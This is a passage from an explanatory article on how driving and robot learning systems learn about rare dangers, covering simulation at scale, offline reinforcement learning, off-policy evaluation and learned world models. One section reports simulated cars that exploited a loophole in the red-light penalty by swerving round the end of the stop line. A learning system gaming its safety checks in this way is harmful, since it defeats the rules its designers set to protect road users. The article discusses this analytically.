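GIGAFLOW applies this on a very large scale. Up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians share each simulated world, and one network with six million parameters controls them all. The program gives each of them different reward weights, so some drive cautiously, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Since no car can see another's weights, each must handle neighbours it can't predict. Training uses no recordings of human drivers. A full run covers 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, and takes under ten days on one machine with eight graphics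 processors.

After training, the cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, meaning collisions or departures from the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention that American drivers average one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, but the two numbers measure different things. For the long test, the team reduced the random disturbances and let the cars make decisions more often. They also set every driver in the simulation to put safety first, which isn't possible with drivers in real traffic.

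Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also tested the policy on three outside benchmarks without training it on them, and it beat the previous best result on each. On Waymax, which uses recorded roads and traffic situations, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios. The team reviewed them all and considered only five both avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the others happened because a car controlled by the benchmark behaved unreasonably or because the scenario started with a collision already happening. This is stronger evidence than the 3 million km because other people designed the test, but the team assigned the blame itself and the driving was still simulated. They write that nobody can make claims about the physical world until techniques for transferring the policy have been applied.

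The Tartu team tried to reproduce the approach with networks about a tenth of the size. The team's two policies had driving scores of 29 and 30 out of 100 on CARLA's standard test routes, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW's policy.

Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, move closer to real-world driving by having the policy drive from images. They first train a teacher that receives exact positions, as in GIGAFLOW, and then train a second network to imitate the teacher from simple rendered pictures in which cars are boxes. Finally, they retrain only the part that processes images, using pairs of rendered and real pictures. On HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator, the resulting policy narrowly beat the best earlier method, completing about half of each route on average. This test measures how well the driving carries over to realistic images, but it did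 not involve a real car.

Some machines have successfully used skills learned in simulation in the real world. Aljalbout and colleagues cite racing drones that outperformed human champions and four-legged robots that learned to walk over difficult terrain. But racing drones carry no passengers, so a crash is less dangerous than in a vehicle that does.

### Somebody has to say what counts as unsafe

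Even a perfect copy of Tartu's physics would not include the rule that cars must stop at red lights. The team had to write that rule as a penalty, and its version had a loophole. The simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and a car loses points if it crosses the line while the line is red. Some cars learned to avoid the penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane and driving round the end of the line into the junction. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 110 red-light violations in CARLA, and about 16 per cent were of this kind.

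Most of the rest came from a difference in how two sets of programmers defined running a red light. The Tartu simulator penalises a car for touching a red line, whereas CARLA also counts a violation if the light changes after the car has crossed the line but before it has fully entered the junction. The benchmarks used for GIGAFLOW differ in similar ways. CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another car, while nuPlan ignores it.

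The Tartu team did not penalise cars for failing to give way at the line where a side road meets a main road. In 63 staged meetings between a car on the main road and one on the side road, the cars never collided, but the main-road car gave way in 59 per cent of cases. When the team hid the lines from the cars, the outcome changed in only one meeting. The arrangement works because the same network drives both cars, but a human on the main road would expect to go first. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this difference from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads, since they may be unable to coordinate safely with people.

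The car did worse with pedestrians. When someone was walking across a marked crossing, it drove over the crossing in front of them in 15 per cent of cases.

A penalty also has to reflect how bad the event is. At the strictest setting in the Tartu simulator, a car that hits the edge of the road at 36 km/h loses 2 points and the drive ends. Reaching all eight waypoints earns 2 points. The penalty is the same whether the edge is a kerb or has a 300-metre drop behind it, because the simulator doesn't model drops, and somebody would have to add one for the mountain road.

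### Waiting for a one-in-a-million event

Even if the programmers include a danger, the car may hardly ever meet it. Suppose rocks fall onto the road in front of the car once per million kilometres on average. The chance of meeting at least one rockfall in $N$ kilometres is

$$1 - e^{-N/1{,}000{,}000}$$

which is 63 per cent after a million kilometres and 95 per cent after 3 million. One encounter doesn't teach a network much, so suppose it needs 1,000. That takes a billion kilometres on average, or nearly 2,300 years for one real car averaging 50 km/h day and night. At GIGAFLOW's speed of 7.2 million km an hour, it takes about six days and costs up to $5,000. But if the event happens only once per billion kilometres, the same 1,000 encounters take nearly 16 years and up to $5 million, and a simulator that also renders realistic camera images would need far more computing per kilometre.

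Engineers can instead make the rocks fall more often. If the program drops them once every 100 km, the car meets 1,000 rockfalls in 100,000 km, which GIGAFLOW simulates in 50 seconds. But the car trains in a world where rockfalls are 10,000 times too common, so it may learn to creep along every mountain road.

Reweighting corrects for this. Each kilometre gets a weight equal to its real probability divided by its probability in the simulator. For a kilometre with a rockfall, that is

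$$w = \frac{1/1{,}000{,}000}{1/100} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

and for a kilometre without one, it is about 1.01. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 rockfalls end in an accident. Counting them directly gives one accident every 500 km, which is absurdly high. With the weights, they count as 200 × 1/10,000 = 0.02 accidents in 100,000 km, or one per 5 million km. This is what it should be, since a fifth of the rockfalls end badly and there is one rockfall per million kilometres. The estimate has a standard error of about 6 per cent. Getting the same precision from ordinary driving would take the full billion kilometres.

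Designers can apply the same weights to the training data. The corrections to the policy are then the same on average as in ordinary driving, but they vary far less because they no longer depend on whether a rock happened to fall that week. Designers who want extra caution can set the weight on rockfalls somewhat higher than the formula gives.

This calculation depends on two things that the simulator can't supply. The engineers have to know how often rocks really fall, and if the true rate is ten times higher than they assumed, so is this part of the accident rate. They also have to think of including rockfalls. Another kind of accident that isn't on the list and happens once per 10 million km has only a 1 per cent chance of turning up in those 100,000 km.

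GIGAFLOW doesn't need a list. It discards up to 80 per cent of the collected steps, those where the action turned out about as well as the network had predicted, and trains on the rest. This removes most of the uneventful driving on straight roads from the training data and keeps the surprises. But the simulator still has to generate all the ordinary driving in which the surprises occur.

### ChauffeurNet's manufactured accidents

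Engineers can also create simulated accidents from recordings of safe driving. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) did this in *ChauffeurNet* at Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars. They trained a network by imitation, meaning that it learned to reproduce what expert drivers did. The recordings amounted to about 60 days of continuous driving and contained no real collisions. A collision was unlikely in that much driving, because at an average of 40 km/h it comes to less than 60,000 km, and even ordinary drivers go much further than that between reported crashes.

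The recordings also lacked small mistakes. An expert stays near the middle of the lane, so the network had few examples of how to return there after drifting. When it drove by itself in simulation, a slight error put it in an unfamiliar position, where it made a larger error.

To fill both holes, Bansal and colleagues altered some of the recorded paths. They shifted the car's position at the midpoint of a path by up to half a metre both lengthwise and sideways, and turned the car by up to 60 degrees. Then they fitted a smooth curve from the original start through the new position to the original end. They discarded curves that were too sharp to drive but kept those that hit another vehicle or left the road. The altered examples counted a tenth as much as real ones in training, so that the network wouldn't learn to swerve.

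A network that only copied these examples would copy the crashes too. Bansal and colleagues therefore also penalised the network whenever the car's predicted position overlapped another object or the area outside the road. They dropped the imitation target for a random half of the examples, which gave the penalties more influence.

To find out which changes mattered, they compared five versions on simulated scenarios, with 20 variations of each:

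| Version | Passing a parked car | Recovering after starting off course |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Hit it about half the time, and sometimes got stuck | Never |
| With altered paths | Hit it about half the time | Half the time |
| With altered paths and penalties | Hit it about half the time | Half the time |
| The same, with imitation at half weight | Hit it about half the time | Always |
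| The same, with imitation ignored in half the examples | Hit it 10 per cent of the time | Always |

Training on the altered paths taught the car to recover, at least at lower speeds, but examples of crashes did little to help it with the parked car until the penalties had enough weight. Twenty variations is a small sample, and some of the starting speeds probably left too little room for any driver. The last version also did worse behind a slow vehicle than the version with imitation at half weight, twice grazing the edge of the road as it tried to pass.

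Another test showed that recorded drives can be a misleading way to judge driving. The version trained only by imitation predicted experts' paths on ordinary recorded drives more accurately than the final version did, but drove much worse. In the recordings, the car was always where an expert had driven it, so the test didn't measure how either version would drive after its own mistakes.

Bansal and colleagues then tested the final version in a real car, where it handled stop signs and turns as it had in simulation. They published videos but no failure rate, and wrote that the model was not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software. But it had learned something about collisions without having one, from the geometry of the altered paths and from engineers who had specified that overlapping with another vehicle is bad.

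### Generated scenes

ChauffeurNet could only alter paths within scenes that a real car had recorded. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a model that generates new scenes, including a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, an elephant, and a vehicle coming the wrong way. Engineers describe the scene in words or specify the road layout and the other traffic, and the model produces matching camera images and laser scans. It can also start from a recorded drive and show what the car would have seen on a different route.

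Waymo's model is a learned simulator adapted from Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Engineers still decide which dangers to request. According to Waymo, this general training lets the company explore situations that its own cars have never encountered. For example, a car can practise in a simulated flood because the model has learned from videos of real ones. But a snow-covered bridge can look convincing even if the simulated car doesn't slide on it as a real one would, and Waymo's announcement includes no measurements of how closely the two match.

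Waymo also claims nearly 200 million miles of fully autonomous driving on real roads and billions of miles in virtual worlds. The real miles are evidence of how the whole system performs, but Waymo doesn't compare cars that practised on generated scenes with cars that didn't. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations. It therefore remains unknown how much practice in a simulated tornado improves a car's driving in a real one.

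## Learning from recorded experience

A simulator can include a rockfall only if its engineers think of one. A year of a bus driver's recorded trips over the mountain includes real ice, real traffic and events that nobody would have thought to program. But an agent that learns only from these recordings can't collect data on anything they leave out.

Each step in the log contains a state, the driver's action, the reward and the next state. Q-learning's update uses only these four items, so the simplest offline learner is ordinary Q-learning that reads its steps from a file. Levine and colleagues describe this method and warn that it often fails.

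### Copying drivers and combining them

Imitation learning, or behavioural cloning, is the main alternative. A network learns to copy the recorded actions without using rewards, as in ChauffeurNet, but one mistake can lead to more. If the network errs in a share $\epsilon$ of recorded situations, its mistakes over $H$ steps can grow like $H^2\epsilon$. A minute at ten decisions a second is 600 steps, so the network could make about 36 mistakes even if $\epsilon$ is one in 10,000. If an expert also labelled the situations the car reached, the figure would be $H\epsilon$, or 0.06, but the car would have to drive during training.

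Offline reinforcement learning can do better than any recorded driver because it uses the rewards. Suppose the road to the pass goes through a village. One driver collects 30 points before the village and 10 after it, and another collects 10 and then 30. A network that copies each of them half the time averages 40 points, the same as the drivers. Q-learning works backwards from the pass to the village. The best recorded route between them earns 30 points, so taking the first driver's route to the village is worth 30 + 30 = 60 points, even though no driver made that whole trip.

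*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) tested this ability on a simulated four-legged robot that had to cross mazes by joining parts of recorded walks. Cloning scored 0 in all four medium and large mazes. Conservative Q-learning scored 61 and 54 in the medium mazes, and 16 and 15 in the large ones.

Cloning remains a good choice when the recorded drivers are excellent. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare upper limits on how far each method falls short of the best policy, for tasks where a whole drive earns at most 1 point. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limits are

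$$\text{cloning: } \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2}+\frac{SH}{N} \qquad\quad \text{offline RL: } \sqrt{\frac{C^*SH}{N}}+\frac{C^*SH}{N}$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $N$ the number of recorded steps. $C^*$ measures how poorly the log covers what the best policy would do, and equals 1 if the recorded drivers were perfect. With 100 states, 100 steps and a million recorded steps, perfect drivers give a limit of 0.01 for cloning and 0.11 for offline learning. If $C^*$ is 1.01, cloning's limit jumps to 0.51, while the other stays at 0.11. A hundred times more data then brings offline learning down to 0.01 but leaves cloning at 0.50, because cloning keeps copying the drivers' faults.

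Neither method works well in situations missing from the log. The 2022 paper finds that, with perfect demonstrations and no further assumptions about the environment, both do equally badly in those situations because they have to choose actions at random.

### The action nobody took

Every recorded driver turned at the cliff edge, so the log contains no result for going straight there. Turning has a value of 5. The neural network still estimates a value for going straight. Suppose that estimate is 8, perhaps because going straight earned many points on the rest of the road. The learner then goes straight because 8 is higher than 5.

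An online learner would make the same choice, fall, and receive −100. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate would drop to 8 + 0.1 × (−100 − 8) = −2.8, so on the next visit it would turn. Levine and colleagues note that acting in the environment corrects over-optimistic values in this way. An offline learner gets no such correction. The car goes over the edge the first time someone puts the finished policy on the road, and would do so again on every later visit because it is no longer learning.

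The error also spreads to the previous step, because Q-learning updates that step's value using the highest estimate at the edge. If driving up to the edge earns 1 point, that step now appears to be worth 1 + 8 = 9 instead of 6, so the policy favours routes that lead to the edge.

Such errors are common because the learner picks the action with the highest estimate, which tends to select overestimates. Suppose a state has ten unrecorded actions, each with a true value of 3, and the network's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 8 or −2. The estimates are right on average, but the chance that at least one of them is 8, and so beats the recorded action's 5, is $1-(1/2)^{10}$, or 99.9 per cent.

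More recordings of the same kind don't necessarily help. In an experiment with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the learner's score rose at first and then fell sharply as offline training continued, and larger datasets generally didn't prevent the fall. Kumar and colleagues reported in 2020 that a standard online method scored −1.9 after training on recordings of an expert HalfCheetah, while cloning scored 107 on the same data. An expert scores about 100 on this scale.

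### Pessimism about unfamiliar actions

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, deliberately lowers the estimates for actions that the recordings don't support. It looks for the value function $Q$ that minimises

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\right)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\left[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\right]$$

Here $D$ is the log, $\pi_\beta$ is the recorded drivers' policy and $\mu$ is a policy that favours actions with high estimates. The first term lowers the estimates of actions that $\mu$ favours, and the second raises the estimates of actions the drivers took. The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength of these two terms. The last term is the usual one, which pulls each recorded action's estimate towards its target $y$, the reward plus the estimated value of what follows.

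One variant weights each action by $e^{Q}$. Suppose that, at the edge, the learner's estimates are 8 for going straight and 5 for turning. Going straight then receives 95 per cent of the downward pressure. If the net effect is to lower its estimate by 6, to 2, and leave the estimate for turning at 5, the learner will turn. At that point, going straight receives only 5 per cent of the pressure.

But suppose there is also a bridge at the edge that no recorded driver used. The bridge is safe and leads to a better road.

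| Action at the edge | In the log? | True value | Network's estimate | Estimate after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | Yes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Go straight over the edge | No | −100 | 8 | 2 |
| Cross the bridge | No | 8 | 8 | 2 |

The penalty makes the learner avoid both the bridge and the cliff because they are unfamiliar. The learner has not learned that the cliff is dangerous, and its estimates do not distinguish a fatal unfamiliar action from an excellent one.

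Even a recorded action can lose out if it is rare. For a single decision, CQL scores a policy $\pi$ at its true value minus

$$\alpha\sum_a \pi(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_\beta(a)}-1\right)$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.06 and one driver in a hundred crossed the bridge and earned 8. A policy that always crosses then scores 8 − 0.06 × 99 = 2.06, while one that always turns scores almost exactly 5. The highest-scoring policy crosses on about a quarter of its drives. If ten drivers in a hundred had crossed, always crossing would score 7.46.

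Kumar and colleagues prove in the 2020 paper that, with a large enough $\alpha$, the learned value of the policy is at most its true value. The proof assumes that each action has some chance of appearing in the data in every recorded state, so it doesn't strictly cover an action that nobody took. At the edge, the size of the penalty depends on how the network generalises. If the first estimate for going straight had been 12, a penalty of 6 would have left it at 6, and the car would still have gone over.

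CQL did best on mixed recordings. On data that combined expert and random movement from a simulated walker, it scored 91 and cloning scored 0.7. The two scored about the same on recordings of an expert HalfCheetah. However, *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a 2021 paper, shows that CQL's scores fell as the share of random data grew. CQL's penalty keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, which hurts performance when most of that behaviour is poor.

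### Accidents, near misses and safe driving

A learner needs evidence of danger in the log to know that the cliff is dangerous and not just unfamiliar. The most direct evidence is someone else's accident. If one recorded driver went straight and fell, the log contains the −100, and the learner can learn the right value without falling.

Such records are scarce. A bus driver who covers 20,000 km a year has a 2.4 per cent chance of recording a crash in that time, at the American average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km. A company with a thousand such drivers would record about 24 crashes a year, few of them at a cliff. Learning from these records also still depends on other people having had the accidents.

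A crash record shows what to avoid but not what to do instead, so a network that copied it would learn to crash. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, therefore use collisions to train the value estimates but only successful runs to train the policy. In simulation, offline learning on a simple mixture of both kinds of run collided in 14.8 per cent of tests, compared with 12.3 per cent for offline learning on successes alone and 13.1 per cent for cloning. These differences are no larger than the variation between training runs, about 3 percentage points, so they are weak evidence that mixing does harm and no evidence that it helps. Wang and colleagues report that using collisions only for the value estimates consistently reduced collisions, both in simulation and on real robots. They collected their training data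 in a simulator, where collisions do no damage.

Near misses are more common than accidents, and they also show how to recover. Whether a learner picks up caution from them depends on how the driving is scored. Suppose one driver takes the hairpin at 40 km/h and another takes it at 60 with a wheel on the gravel. If the reward counts only progress, the second driver scores higher, and the learner will prefer to drive that way. It learns to keep off the gravel only if someone has assigned a safety cost to driving there. Many methods assume that the log includes these costs. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), for example, assumes that every step has a cost and that the data include both safe and unsafe drives.

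From a log of only safe driving, an agent can learn how the car responds to its controls and which actions are usual. The log has no examples of harm, so the agent needs another source to learn what is unsafe. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan et al., 2026) uses a language model to turn written descriptions of unsafe states into a cost function, then generates examples of unsafe behaviour with a world model trained on the recorded data. On simulated tasks with few or no violations in the data, adding this step to existing offline methods reduced the number of violations their policies committed. The method depends on someone being able to describe the danger in words.

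### Working out what other actions would have done

CQL penalises unrecorded actions because it has no way to predict their outcomes. For a car, a simple physical model often can. *Learning to drive from a world on rails* (Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl) uses such a model to score 28 actions at every moment of a recorded drive, including the ones the driver didn't take.

They first fit a model of how the car moves. Its equations treat the car as a kind of bicycle, so they only have to estimate a few quantities from data, such as the wheelbase and the effect of the throttle. They needed just 2,400 frames of random driving to do this. Next, they replay the recorded traffic and work backwards from the end of each recording. At each moment, they calculate the value of every combination of position, speed and heading on a grid around the car, using the car model to find where each action leads. Finally,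 they train a network to choose high-value actions from camera images and the car's speed.

The method assumes that the car's actions don't affect anyone else, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is false. Suppose a van slowed down in the recording to let the bus pull out. In the replay, the van slows down regardless of what the learner does, so the learner may learn to rely on a gap that a real van driver would leave only for a bus that was already moving. The opposite error occurs when the learner changes lanes in front of a recorded car, which then drives into it where a real driver would have braked.

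The policy still outperformed its competitors in the driving simulator CARLA. In heavy traffic, in an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather, it completed 66 per cent of routes, compared with 12 per cent for an imitation method trained on the same data. It scored 31 on CARLA's public leaderboard, where the previous best entry, a model-free learner that used 40 times as much data, scored 25. But it was far from safe, running about 13 red lights per hour in the hardest of those conditions.

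The knowledge came partly from the recorded traffic and partly from the bicycle equations. The designers wrote the reward, which is higher when the car stops near other traffic and at red lights. The random driving took place in the CARLA simulator, so any collisions hurt no one.

### Checking a policy without driving it

Before anyone puts a learned policy on the mountain, they will want to know how well it drives. Estimating this from recordings of other drivers is called off-policy evaluation. The standard method weights each recorded drive by how much more, or less, likely it would have been under the new policy, just as engineers can correct for rockfalls that are too frequent in a simulator:

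$$\hat J(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}{\pi_\beta(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}\right)R_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of drives and $R_i$ is the total reward of drive $i$.

Suppose a drive consists of one decision at a gentle bend. In ten recorded drives, the driver braked eight times, earning 5 points each time, and coasted twice, earning 10 each time. The new policy would brake 40 per cent of the time and coast 60 per cent. Each braking drive gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, and each coasting drive a weight of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. Without running the new policy, we can estimate its average score as (8 × 0.5 × 5 + 2 × 3 × 10) / 10 = 8 points. This matches its expected score, 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 8.

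Real drives involve many decisions, and the weights of those decisions multiply. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight is 0.8 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 3² = 2 for one bend and $2^H$ for $H$ bends. The variance of the weights is $2^H-1$, which is 1 for one bend, 1,023 for ten and over a million for twenty. Nearly all the recorded drives then have weights close to zero, and the estimate depends on whether the log happens to contain one of the few with weights in the thousands. The variance grows more slowly for a policy closer to the recorded one. If the policy brakes 75 per cent of the time, the variance is only 0.17 after ten bends, although it reaches about 11,000 after 600 decisions.

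The method fails at the cliff. A policy that always goes straight gives zero probability to what every recorded driver did, so every drive gets a weight of 0. The method estimates the policy's score as 0 points, but the true score is −100.

Levine and colleagues describe several improvements, such as leaving out the weights of later decisions when counting an earlier reward, or combining the weights with a learned model. But they say the variance is still too high in many practical problems. Policies that drive differently from the people in the log most need checking and are also the hardest to check.

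### From the log back to the real machine

Recent studies mostly find that offline reinforcement learning makes vehicles safer than imitation does. *From Imitation to Optimization* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) compares a CQL policy with cloned policies, all trained on recorded driving. In 1,000 unseen scenarios from a Waymo dataset, the CQL policy succeeded 3.2 times as often as the best cloned policy, and its collision rate was 7.4 times lower. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Noguchi and Yamamoto, 2025) also reports substantially lower collision rates than imitation for a policy that drives from camera images. The policy learned from a fixed set of simulator recordings, and training kept it close to paths derived from expert driving.

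*CoIRL-AD* (2025) combines imitation with reinforcement learning on real recordings and reports its largest gains in difficult situations. This evidence is weaker because the test compares planned paths over the next three seconds with what happened in the recording, and ChauffeurNet's designers found that a network can do well on recorded drives and still drive badly. The difficult situations were also those where the rival method had done worst, which favours any other method. For robots, *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that its policies consistently stayed within set safety limits, though such limits can still permit occasional accidents.

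Developers often want to continue training on the real machine, because a log rarely contains everything. Levine and colleagues describe a robot arm that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 recorded attempts and still improved considerably with further practice. But further practice means exploring again. The car at the edge has an estimate of 2 for both the cliff and the bridge, and if it has only its own experience, it must try one to tell them apart.

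*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) studied this stage with a robot arm that had already learned from demonstrations. Existing methods often caused failures that a person had to fix, such as pushing an object out of reach. The proposed method uses two more sets of recordings. A world model learns from examples of failures to predict whether the arm's next few steps will end in one. A second policy, trained on examples of recoveries, steers the arm away from failure and takes over whenever the predicted risk is too high. In three tasks on a real arm, the method reduced failures during practice by 73 per cent on average and improved performance by 11 per cent.

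At that rate, about 27 of every 100 failures still happen. That may be acceptable for a robot arm that pushes objects around a table. A team can fairly easily record a few examples of objects falling off, but nobody can collect examples of passengers going over a cliff in the same way.

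## Learning from imagined rollouts in a learned world model

A world model may be able to predict a fall that nobody has recorded, which would let the car go over the edge in an imagined rollout before its first real drive. How much the car learns about the real edge this way depends on the model's training data and on how far ahead the model has to predict.

### From recorded steps to a better policy

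In training in imagination, as Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, define it, a learned dynamics model generates rollouts, a learned reward model scores them, and the policy improves on the scores without any contact with the real environment during the update. The idea goes back to Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990, which mixed real steps with imagined ones. On the mountain road, it works like this:

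1. Collect recorded drives.
2. Train a network to predict the next state and the reward from the state and the action.
3. Pick a starting state from the recordings, such as the car 30 metres before the hairpin at 50 km/h.
4. Let the policy choose an action and the model predict the state a tenth of a second later. Let the policy choose again in the predicted state, and continue for 20 steps.
5. Add up the predicted rewards, and make the actions in high-scoring rollouts more likely.
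6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many thousands of times, then put the policy on the road.

Many models predict a compressed summary of the scene, called a latent state, instead of a full camera image. Rollouts then take much less computation, but the summary may leave out a hazard, and people can't easily inspect it.

An agent can also use the model while driving, through model predictive control. It predicts the results of many action sequences, starts the best one and then plans again. This may be too slow for a fast-moving robot, and the plan ignores anything that happens after its last step. A policy trained in imagination may not need the model while driving, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, point out that it can retain biases it learned from the model.

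### Fixed recordings and fresh ones

The recordings in step 1 can stay the same, or the agent can go back to the road for more. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes examples of both. Dreamer 4 learned to play the video game Minecraft inside a world model trained largely on existing video and action data. World-VLA-Loop, a method for robots, feeds the updated policy's rollouts back into the model, because a fixed model fails most often in states that only the updated policy visits.

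The same thing would happen on the mountain. A model trained on a bus driver's trips predicts well along the bus driver's line. As the policy improves, it may take the hairpin on a different line, where the model has little data. New drives would fill that gap, but the car would then be learning online again, and if the model wrongly predicts that the new line is safe, the car may go over the edge. Training in imagination therefore rules out accidents during training only if the recordings are fixed, and then any errors in the model remain until somebody uses the policy.

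### A penalty for imagined falls

A larger penalty couldn't prevent the first fall for the Q-learner at the edge, because it had no effect until the car fell. With a world model, an imagined fall can trigger the penalty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) derives how large the penalty has to be.

They assume that an engineer can say which states are violations, such as the car being over the edge. The engineer doesn't have to know which states are irrecoverable, meaning states where a violation hasn't happened yet but is inevitable. They also assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that a violation happens within $H^*$ steps of the action that makes it inevitable.

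Let every ordinary reward lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. A car that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives $-C$ at every step from then on. The most an unsafe action can earn is $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps, followed by $-C$ forever. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, this is worth

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H^*})-C\gamma^{H^*}}{1-\gamma}$$

A safe action leads to a state from which the car can stay safe forever, so with the best choices afterwards it is worth at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. Every safe action is better than every unsafe one if the first amount is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by $1-\gamma$ and solving for $C$ gives

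$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}$$

which matches the condition in the paper. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and an $H^*$ of 10, $C$ has to exceed about 0.106. That looks small, but the car pays it at every later step. In ten steps of reckless driving it can earn at most 9.56 points, and at the threshold the endless penalty takes away exactly 9.56. If the danger can take 100 steps to appear, the threshold rises to 1.73, and for 500 steps it is about 151.

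(There is a small slip in the counting. The paper's assumption counts $H^*$ steps from the irrecoverable state, whereas its proof counts them from the action that led there, one step earlier. Read literally, the assumption requires an exponent of $H^*+1$, which raises the threshold in the first example from 0.106 to 0.117.)

The condition guarantees safety only if the agent can work out the true values, which requires a perfect model. Thomas and colleagues therefore extend the result to a model that predicts a set of possible next states. If the set always includes the true next state, the agent can value each action by the worst state in the set. If some action has a worst-case value of at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, the action the agent chooses is safe. Far from the recorded data, the set may have to be so large that no action meets this threshold, and safety is then not guaranteed.

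The practical algorithm relaxes this. It trains an ensemble of networks on the same data, each starting with different random weights. It averages over their predictions because using the worst one made the agent too cautious to explore. It predicts ten steps ahead from recorded states. After each real episode, it retrains the networks and recalculates $C$ from the rewards observed so far.

Thomas and colleagues tested it on four simulated robots. Each had to move forward without falling over or, in one case, without touching the ground with its head. They counted every violation during training, over five runs per method. Their agents earned at least as much reward as those trained with several safety methods that lack a world model, with a fraction of the violations. Removing the penalty led to more violations, and setting $C$ higher by hand led to fewer violations but slower learning.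 The agents still committed some violations because they collected their first data with a random policy, and a robot that moves at random soon falls over.

*Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (Ji and Filieri, 2023) presents a variant called counterexample-guided training, in which the agent is not told in advance which states are unsafe. It discovers them by entering them, and uses its experience to build a coarse map of safe and unsafe regions. When violations become too frequent, a program searches the map for the smallest part in which the agent is likely to break its safety limit. The agent practises there on replayed steps from its past until its value estimates for the actions that led to violations have dropped, then returns to the real environment.

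In one grid world, this raised the share of safe episodes during exploration from 30 per cent to 57 per cent. Ji and Filieri report that it reduced violations by an average of 40.3 per cent over four environments, compared with standard Q-learning or a DQN, but their table shows that this figure is the relative increase in the share of safe episodes. The share of unsafe episodes fell by about 29 per cent on average. In the first grid world, 43 per cent of episodes were still unsafe, as one would expect when an agent learns its world model from its own accidents.

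### What a model can predict if it has never seen a fall

An imagined penalty works only if the model correctly predicts that the car will cross the edge. The model doesn't have to predict the rest of the fall, as long as an engineer's rule or a person's judgement identifies crossing the edge as bad. How well the model can predict the crossing depends on what the recordings contain.

| Recordings | What the model can learn about the drop | What it lacks |
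|---|---|---|
| Include falls | Which speeds and lines take a car over the edge | Falls unlike the recorded ones |
| Include near misses but no falls | How a slide starts and how it grows with speed | Slides that the driver couldn't stop |
| Include neither | How the car responds in ordinary driving | Any evidence that the edge differs from more road |

Near misses are valuable, but they can also mislead. Suppose the edge is 3 metres away, and cars in the recordings slid half a metre at 50 km/h, 1 metre at 55 and 2 metres at 60. The network could learn that the slide doubles with every extra 5 km/h, which correctly suggests that a car at 65 km/h would slide 4 metres and fall. It could also learn that slides always stop before the edge. Both patterns fit every recording, so the training data doesn't favour the one that would save the car.

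Robot models do tend to be optimistic in this way. *MiraBench* (2026), which tests how reliably world models predict the results of actions, includes a case in which a robot should fail to lift a milk carton, but the predicted video showed a clean, realistic lift. The suggested explanation is that the model had seen mostly successes and produced the usual outcome.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured this optimism on a real robot arm that moved a cup. A world model trained only on successful demonstrations made predictions that looked more like success than failure for 27 of 30 action sequences that had actually failed. They then altered successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip or letting go too early, carried out the altered actions and recorded the results. Two models trained on both the successful demonstrations and these recordings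 made the same mistake for 10 and 12 of the 30 sequences.

In simulation, Xu and colleagues compared training the model on their altered demonstrations with training it on an equal number of failures by a robot following its own policy. With the altered demonstrations, the model's predicted value was 0.124 higher for successful actions than for failing ones. With the policy's failures, the difference was 0.014. An altered demonstration begins the same way as a successful one, so the pair shows that a different action changed the outcome. If the log contains only one action for each situation, a model can fit it perfectly without learning what any other action would do.

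A model can also become less optimistic without becoming more accurate. On one set of simulated tasks, the models predicted success for only 2.5 per cent of failing actions, but they also predicted failure for about 99 per cent of successful ones, so they hadn't learned to tell the two apart.

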